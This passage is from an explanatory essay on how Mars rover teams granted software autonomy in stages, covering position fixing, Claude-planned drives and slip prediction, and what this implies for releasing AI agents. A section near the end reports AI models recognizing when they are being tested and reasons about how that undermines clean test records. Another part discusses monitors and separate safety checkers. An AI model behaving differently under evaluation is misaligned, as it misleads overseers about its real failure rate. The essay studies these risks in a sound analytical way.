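7. It scores each position and picks the lowest score, then fits a smooth surface to the scores around it to place the rover more finely than one square.

The score for a position (x, y) is

S(x, y) = S_C(x, y) + α S_E(x, y)

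S_C is the number of brightness comparisons that differ between the rover's view and the map. S_E is the sum of the squared differences in height between the two, after the software subtracts each one's average height. α sets the weight given to height, and the designers gave brightness more weight.

The census step matters most because the rover and the orbiter photograph the same ground at different times, with the Sun in different places. Suppose three neighboring squares have brightnesses of 60, 80 and 100 in the orbital picture and 50, 70 and 75 in the rover's. The brightnesses differ by unequal amounts, but their order is the same, so comparing the squares gives the same result in both pictures.

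The engineers tested the program on all 264 panoramas available from the rover's first two and a half years, using the specialists' positions as the correct answers. The average error was 0.36 meters and the largest was 1.07 meters. The mission counted an error of more than 5 meters as a failure, so the program had none. Two common matching methods failed on 225 and 216 of the same panoramas, and the program failed on 185 when the engineers removed the census step. The specialists' positions are accurate only to about half a meter, so some of the program's average error may come from them.

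Even after 264 successes without a failure, the true failure rate could be around 1%. The panoramas also came from Jezero Crater, which the rover was about to leave.

### How the rover rejects a wrong position

The matching would take hours on Perseverance's main computers, so the engineers moved it to the Helicopter Base Station, a box on the rover that had relayed messages to Ingenuity, the small helicopter that Perseverance carried to Mars. The base station has the same type of processor as many smartphones from the mid-2010s. JPL says it is more than 100 times faster than the main computers, while Maimone and colleagues report a speedup of more than 20 times.

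Unlike the main computers, the base station has little protection from radiation, which can flip bits in its memory between 0 and 1. In *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions*, Nash, Verma and colleagues (2026) simulated a harsh radiation environment and predicted about 4,300 corrupted bits a day. A wrong position could be dangerous because it would shift every keep-out zone.

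The base station therefore calculates the position, restarts to clear its memory, and calculates it again. One of the main computers then decides whether to accept the answer. It rejects the answer if any of these things happens:

- The two results disagree.
- A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, shows that a file has changed.
- The search began from the wrong starting position.
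- The correction is larger than a set limit.
- Either of two confidence measures is too low.

If a position fix is rejected, the rover keeps its old position estimate and its larger uncertainty. At worst, it stops early and waits for Earth, as it did before. Running the program twice catches random memory errors, but a flaw in the matching method would produce the same wrong answer both times. Only the limit on the correction and the confidence measures guard against such a flaw.

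### Two and a half years of trials

The team gave the software more authority in steps, as earlier teams had with Field D* and AEGIS.

| Date | Sol | What the team tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 859 | Running a program on the base station without disturbing the helicopter's software | Success |
| September 2023 | 914 | Matching pictures the rover had taken earlier | Success |
| December 2024 | 1360 | The whole process, without updating the rover's position | A picture failed to reach the base station |
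| January 2025 | 1398 | The same again | The two results differed by 1 millimeter, so the rover rejected them |
| June 2025 | 1539 | A test of the base station's memory | 15 faulty locations |
| November 2025 | 1686 and 1693 | The program with faulty memory blocked off | No errors |
| February 2, 2026 | 1762 | The whole process, updating the rover's position | Success on the second and third attempts |

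A 1-millimeter difference doesn't matter for driving, but the rules required identical answers. The engineers traced the difference to memory cells that could not hold their charge and changed from 1 to 0. These faulty cells also explained some odd errors during the helicopter's mission. JPL reports about 25 damaged bits, while Maimone and colleagues count at least 46. The engineers wrote a program that occupies the faulty parts of the memory so the localization software cannot use them. The program worked only once in its first three runs on Mars, in August 2025, and the engineers had to reduce how much memory it claimed.

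New weak cells kept appearing, so the engineers also relaxed the safety check. The main computer now accepts two answers that agree to within 10 centimeters, which is small compared with the uncertainty that remains after a successful fix. The engineers made this change only after they had found the cause of the disagreement.

Testing on Earth was harder than usual because OPTIMISM was unavailable while engineers developed the first version of the rover's new software. They did not find two bugs until later system tests. After a position fix, the software failed to realign the rover's terrain map, and a command meant to check files for damage also changed the checksums stored in them. Verma and colleagues report that engineers wrote patches and got them approved within days.

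Quick patches are rare on Perseverance because managers want the rover to last until another mission can collect its samples. Maimone and colleagues count only two "hot patches", which change the running software without replacing the stored copy, compared with 13 in Curiosity's first ten years. Both seem to have been for global localization, so managers evidently wanted it enough to accept some extra risk.

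On sol 1762, after a 159-meter AutoNav drive, the rover's first attempt at a position fix failed because an image file was corrupted. The next two attempts gave identical results. The rover shifted its estimated position by 1.27 meters and cut its uncertainty from 8.4 meters to 1.5. Before the fix, a 10-meter gap between two keep-out zones would have been closed to the rover, and afterward 7 meters of it would have been usable.

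The position estimate had been off by less than 1% of the distance driven, but the software was allowing for an error of about 5%, so the fix on this drive mainly reduced that allowance. Vandi Verma, who leads robotics engineering for the rover's operations, told JPL that people had to keep telling the rover, "You're not lost, you're safe." On sol 1775, after a 36-meter drive along a path people had chosen, a second fix changed the position estimate by 35 centimeters.

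JPL says the rover can now drive "potentially unlimited distances" without contacting Earth, but it needs an orbital map on board, and the one the team sent in December 2025 covered about a square kilometer. Sending pictures to the base station takes about 30 minutes, though the rover can do other work meanwhile. The team planned to run the position fix once per sol, after driving, so it would mainly help with drives that last several sols.

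Neither position fix in February had yet led to a longer drive. The record distance driven without human review was still 699.9 meters, set in April 2022, and the team was still making the new process part of its daily routine. In JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (October 2026), Maimone said that the newest software lets the rover check its position against orbital maps during a drive.

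### Two routes written by an AI model

Global localization let the rover fix its own position, a job previously done on Earth. In December 2025 JPL automated part of the work of choosing waypoints, but kept that work on Earth.

JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, chose the waypoints for two drives. Perseverance drove 210 meters on December 8 (sol 1707) and 246 meters on December 10 (sol 1709). Claude used HiRISE pictures and slope data to identify bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, then laid out a continuous path.

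Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes the work in more detail. JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built each route from ten-meter segments, then criticized and revised its work. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that dates from the Spirit and Opportunity mission.

The routes then went through the following checks:

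- **Simulation.** JPL ran the commands through its "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. This is a software simulation that the team uses every day. Neither JPL nor Anthropic mentions a rehearsal with OPTIMISM, the full-size twin.
- **Human review.** The rover's drivers made minor changes. At a narrow corridor between sand ripples, pictures taken from the ground showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital ones, and the drivers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had.
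- **AutoNav.** The rover still mapped the ground and chose its own path between waypoints. JPL's animation of the second drive shows the paths it was considering.

The rover received the same kind of commands as before, with the same limits on tilt and slip, and people decided whether to send them, so it gained no new authority. JPL describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners", which is too strong because drivers edited it. JPL also says Claude used the same imagery as human planners, but according to Anthropic, Claude had not seen the ground-level pictures.

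### What two drives can show

The drives showed that an AI model could write a usable route in a specialist command language and that experienced drivers found little to change. Two drives are almost no evidence of how often such routes would be bad, because a method that produced a bad route one time in five would still have a 64% chance of producing two good ones.

Reaching the end of the route is also weak evidence that the waypoints were good, because AutoNav can steer around a rock that Claude overlooked. The drivers' edits are more informative. The one that Anthropic describes involved sand, which AutoNav does not reliably detect. Ground-level pictures might have prevented the mistake, so the edit may reflect missing information more than poor judgment.

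A better test would use drives the rover has already made. Drivers could compare routes written by people and by the model, without knowing which were which, and count the serious mistakes in each.

Anthropic, which sells Claude, says the engineers estimate that using it would halve the time they spend planning routes. MobSketch had already made writing the commands quick, so most of the savings would have to come from spending less time studying the terrain. But someone still has to review the route, and the more closely they study the terrain, the less time Claude saves. If they stop studying it closely, they risk relying too much on the automation, which Parasuraman and Riley call misuse.

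JPL also has practical reasons to want AI's help. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left Perseverance's robotics team between September 2024 and December 2025 and that, because of budget cuts, the mission replaced only 40% of them. Verma hopes that generative AI will help rovers drive kilometers at a time while reducing operators' work.

The trial doesn't seem to have changed the normal routine. In October 2026, JPL still described AutoNav as steering between waypoints "selected by rover planners on Earth". This general description does not rule out a few more AI-planned drives.

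### Teaching software to recognize slippery ground

Researchers are also working on AutoNav's trouble with sand. In *Learning to Drive on Mars*, Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained a program on 43,000 pictures from about 500 sols and 45 kilometers of Perseverance's driving. The rover had recorded its slip as it drove, so nobody had to label the terrain by hand.

For each part of a picture, the program makes a low, a middle and a high estimate of slip, written q₁₀, q₅₀ and q₉₀. It then scores the ground:

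score = max(q₉₀ − q₁₀, q₅₀)

A high score means risky ground. If the three slip estimates are 5%, 10% and 60%, the score is 0.55 because the lowest and highest are 55 percentage points apart. The program therefore treats ground as risky when it cannot predict slip well, even if the middle estimate is low.

Given one easy and one difficult patch of ground, the program would rank them correctly about 87% of the time, compared with about 82% for the best rival method. The researchers also ran it on a test rover on Earth with the same wheels and suspension as Perseverance, where it combined its scores with ENav's measurements of tilt and roughness. They designed it to supplement these geometric checks.

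The program has not steered a rover on Mars. Even the test rover's computer was too weak to run it, so a separate machine with a graphics processor did the calculations and sent back the results. Perseverance seldom slipped badly, so its drives provided few examples of bad ground for training. To supply more, the researchers used rocks and sand ripples that the planners or ENav had steered around. The program has therefore learned partly from what happened to the wheels and partly from the cautious route choices of the planners and ENav.

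## What the rover record implies for releasing AI agents in stages

Companies that sell AI agents must decide when to let software act before a person has checked its choice, as rover teams have had to since 1997. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Releasing one in stages means giving it few permissions or few users at first and adding more as evidence builds up. Rover teams introduced AEGIS, the onboard planner and global localization in much this way.

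### Conditions that recur on the rovers

Six conditions recur in the software that rover teams came to rely on. The table shows how three programs met them.

| Condition | AutoNav | AEGIS | On Board Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow task | Find a path to a waypoint | Pick a rock that fits a profile | Set the timing of tasks that people wrote |
| Limits in separate software | The rover stops if it tilts more than 25 degrees | Flight software refuses unsafe pointing | Older fault protection still runs underneath |
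| A working fallback | The rover stops, and people plan the path | People choose the target in the next plan | The team returns to a master sequence |
| Replay of real operations | Mostly simulated drives instead | 246 pictures from Spirit and Opportunity | Plans from sols 100 to 600 |
| Trials of rising consequence | Safe ground first, then unseen ground | Choosing targets first, then firing the laser | Dummy tasks first, then a whole sol |
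| Operators can restrict use | Keep-out zones and slip limits | Target profiles | Allowed times and priorities |

Replay suits driving less well than the other two. A recording of a drive has pictures only from the path the rover took, so engineers cannot use it to learn what would have happened on another path.

Meeting most of these conditions did not guarantee adoption. Remote Agent had a narrow task and an off switch but never went into routine use. Two other cases suggest that a missing condition can cause problems. Opportunity had no separate check for slip when it drove into Purgatory, and planners hardly used visual odometry at first because they had not rehearsed with it. But all these programs came from one laboratory that took similar precautions each time, so we cannot tell from the record which precautions mattered most.

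Engineers wrote the rules in these rover programs themselves, but a neural network's behavior comes from training. The US Air Force Research Laboratory has tried putting separate limits around such a network. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated satellites that fly around another satellite to inspect it. The network proposes each action, and a separate program checks the action against 14 limits on such things as motion, power and temperature, and alters it if it is unsafe. An operator on the ground sets the limits, chooses which trained network to run, and can override it with scripted commands.

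In the experiments, networks that trained with the checking program running came to depend on it in risky situations, unless the training penalized them each time the program stepped in. Such a network may therefore behave worse without the program, so a clean record with the program running is a poor reason to remove it. Hobbs and colleagues did not test how operators respond to the design and left that for later work.

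### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that software fails in a share p of its trials, and that the trials are independent of one another. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

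p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. By Waldram's count, Perseverance's planner had run 257 plans by January 2025 without a fault forcing the team back to master sequences. The upper bound is therefore 3/257, or about 1.2% per plan. A planner that forced a return once in every 86 plans on average would have had a 5% chance of producing that record. The 384 plans completed by September 2025 lower the bound to about 0.8%.

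The failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. A forced return is drastic, and the team had practical reasons to avoid one. Six anomaly reports from the same 257 plans involved failed tasks. If each came from a different plan, tasks failed in 2.3% of plans, and the upper bound rises to about 4.6%.

The same arithmetic applies to introducing software in stages. JPL has done this at least eight times, with Field D*, target tracking, AEGIS on three rovers, traction control, the planner and global localization. None of its published accounts describes damage to a rover as a result. The shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/8), gives an upper bound of 31% on the chance of damage per introduction. The eight good outcomes are encouraging, but the chance that a ninth would go badly could still be substantial.

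### When the trials are not independent

The rule of three assumes independent trials and a constant failure rate. Consecutive rover plans share a season, a stretch of ground and a version of the software, so 257 plans may amount to far fewer independent tests of the most likely failures. Heating caused more of the planner's failed tasks than its code did, and heating depends on the season. A Martian year lasts about 669 sols, and by January 2025 the planner had covered only 429, so a fault that appears at only one time of year could have stayed hidden however many plans ran in the other seasons.

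The software also changed during those 257 plans. If about half of them came after the team let the planner reorder tasks, the upper bound for that later version rises to about 2.3%.

AutoNav began to fail on rough ground in March 2024. Its record on Perseverance until then was accurate, but it came mostly from easier terrain. Perseverance's first attempt to collect a rock core failed for a similar reason. Ono and colleagues recount that the rock was unexpectedly brittle and crumbled to powder.

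Tests on the ground can mislead in the same way. Remote Agent had completed thousands of runs without the deadlock that stopped its first run in space. Even 1,000 independent runs without a deadlock would have put the 95% upper bound on the deadlock rate at 0.3%. Either its engineers were very unlucky, or the flight differed from the tests in a way that made the deadlock more likely.

### What self-driving cars add

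Self-driving cars have produced far more data than rovers, and researchers worked out early how much they would need. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, calculated how many miles autonomous cars would have to drive to match or beat human drivers in the United States. Their formula for a clean record is the one above, with R = 1 − p as the chance of getting through a mile without a failure and C as the level of confidence:

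C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that autonomous cars are no worse takes 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years. Real cars will have some failures, and allowing for them takes many more miles:

| What the cars must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
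|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than people's, after no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than people's | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test will detect the improvement if it exists. To show an improvement in the death rate, the test fleet would need to drive for about 500 years. Safer cars are harder to measure because they have fewer accidents to count. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other evidence, including simulations and pilot studies.

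Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities, has since come close to the smallest of the mileage figures for deaths. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Detecting differences that large takes far fewer miles than detecting a 20% improvement, but Waymo still doesn't have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

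An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, supports the general result. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Its rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Crash rates in one city therefore don't reliably predict rates in another.

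Waymo's crash comparisons leave out freeways, where its cars have driven too few miles for a comparison. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that cars entering construction zones led to restrictions in May 2026. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, made corrections, and brought the rides back gradually from late July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into a construction closure near Burlingame, and in a separate incident another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo again paused freeway rides nationwide.

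These incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so a comparison of crash rates would not have counted them. Waymo had also followed a staged process. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads. The stages did not prevent the fault or ensure that the first correction worked, but they allowed California to withdraw permission for freeways while Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on city streets. Perseverance's planners made a similar partial withdrawal in 2024, when they took over the driving on rough ground.

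Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so miles from earlier versions are uncertain evidence about the current version. Waymo pools its versions because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes to compare, but it also tests each new version against a set of criteria before release. It then uses the accumulated miles to check whether those criteria were good enough.

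### How people extend permissions to AI agents

The best figures on how people come to rely on an AI agent concern Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, it asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on full auto-approve, which lets it run without asking. Anthropic reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, and that the share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

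Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a request and the point where Claude stops. Anthropic attributes the difference to beginners checking each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

Rover planners made a similar change when they went from commanding each arc to setting waypoints and limits. But nobody on Earth could stop a drive in time, so planners had to set every limit before the rover moved. A person using an agent can stop it partway through, so handing over work gradually is less risky as long as the person is paying attention.

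These figures measure reliance, and some of the increase may have little to do with justified trust. People whose early sessions went badly may have quit before their 750th, which would leave mostly satisfied users in the experienced group. Anthropic adds that some users may just be changing a default they dislike, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. It also notes that software is unusually easy to check because people can run it.

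The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic infers that its models could handle more independence than people were giving them. This resembles Curiosity, whose planners had good reason to trust AutoNav but mostly left it off. But Anthropic sells the agent, so it benefits if customers accept that inference.

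Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic found that it tended to overestimate human involvement.

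Perseverance's drivers often did the opposite, taking the rover through difficult ground themselves and leaving easier ground to AutoNav. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as a task grows longer. If so, people supervise agents least closely on some of the work where mistakes are hardest to foresee.

### New versions, open-ended actions and many operators

Perseverance's managers rarely change its flight software, so the rover's record usually comes from the code now running. AI agents change much faster. Anthropic says that Claude Code improves daily, and new models replace old ones within it. The usual solution is to test each version afresh, as Waymo does, but this takes many tests. By the rule of three, to show that a version makes a serious mistake in fewer than one task in 1,000, testers need 3,000 independent tasks with no serious mistakes, and they need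 them again for the next version.

Agents can build a track record faster than rovers. Perseverance took 16 months to run 257 plans, whereas a popular agent can finish 3,000 tasks very quickly. The harder problem is finding out which tasks failed. Anthropic often cannot link a customer's separate requests into a single piece of work, and cannot always tell whether an action was real or simulated. IIHS found a similar gap in the data on cars. Companies must report crashes, but only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate the other companies' crash rates. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published a series of cases in which its agents misbehaved. Such cases can reveal new kinds of failure, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of tasks the agents carried out.

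Open-ended work is a more serious obstacle. Perseverance's planner can start only sequences that people have written, whereas an agent with access to a computer can write a new program and run it. Nobody can list in advance everything it might do, so it is hard to write the equivalent of a 25-degree tilt limit. Ono and colleagues describe a related problem in spacecraft design. Engineers who write detailed requirements assume they can specify a craft's behavior before launch, but they can't do this for worlds that nobody has visited.

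One paper credits NASA's success on Mars to 22 missions over several decades, each building on earlier ones. It calls that approach "untenable" for the outer solar system, where a single trip can take ten years. The paper is about spacecraft, but the same difficulty applies to any system whose failures would be too serious to repeat. It proposes taking the steps within a single mission, with the craft starting on simple, low-risk tasks and moving to harder ones as it learns about its surroundings.

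Agents also have many more operators than a rover. Perseverance's staff trained together before the planner took over, but Claude Code's users each decide when to stop approving actions, and some stop almost immediately. A developer can release an agent cautiously and still have customers who give it full access on the first day. Rules requiring approval for every action would slow this down, but Anthropic opposes them because it expects them to add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

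Commercial pressure adds to these difficulties. JPL's engineers lose their own mission if their software fails. A company that sells an agent usually earns more when customers give it more work, and some of the harm from failures falls on other people, such as road crews in a construction zone. Rover teams have also faced pressures, including deadlines and declining electrical power, but none of them sold the software.

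### Models that recognize a test

Replaying old plans was useful because Perseverance's planner works from the readings it receives, whether they come from Mars or a testbed. But an AI model may behave differently if it detects a test. In its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated.

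If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its failure rate in real work could be much higher than 3,000 clean tests suggest. More tests of the same kind would not solve the problem, because the model could recognize those too.

Developers can respond by gathering evidence from real use. Anthropic recommends monitoring agents after release, since earlier tests cannot show how people will work with them. Developers could also replay recorded real tasks, which may look less like tests to the agent. But as with driving, replay works only until the agent does something different from the record. Developers then have to simulate how the customer, website or other program would have responded, and the agent may recognize from the simulation that it is being tested.

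### Granting permission task by task

Skeptics of the analogy can cite AutoNav in 2024 and Waymo's freeway driving, where a good record in one setting did not carry over to another. JPL seems to have been wary of relying on past records too, since Perseverance's team introduced AEGIS in stages again even though Curiosity had used it for years.

Waymo, by contrast, argues that when versions that passed its checks do well, people also gain confidence in the checks, and so in its expansion into new areas. This is reasonable where the new area resembles the old ones. But Waymo's cars kept entering freeway construction zones after the corrections in 2026, which is evidence that its process was weaker on freeways.

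Both sides could accept permissions that cover one kind of task at a time. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani describes something close to this for programming agents. At the second level, a person gives the agent a bounded task with a clear goal, constraints and a definition of when it is finished. The person can still interrupt, but judges the work mainly by evidence such as automated tests. At the next level, the agent works toward a goal with more freedom.

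Osmani describes a feature of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, that sends actions crossing a set boundary to a separate reviewer agent for final approval. This resembles the separate software on the rovers but may be a weaker safeguard, because two agents built on similar models could miss the same problems, just as Perseverance's second position calculation would repeat any flaw in the method. A fixed rule, such as one that denies the agent access to a customer's payment system, does not depend on another model's judgment.

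Every restriction on an agent's permissions removes some of the work that customers want it to do. Someone also needs to be able to withdraw permissions. Perseverance's team did so itself, while a regulator took away Waymo's access to California's freeways. Kalra and Paddock recommended rules designed to change as evidence comes in, with pilot studies and scheduled safety reviews.

Anthropic cites Mitchell and colleagues (2025), who argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because the risk grows with autonomy. It also cites Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), who define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer. A staged release does not have to reach the fifth level. After 29 years of driving on Mars, rover teams still set their rovers' goals.
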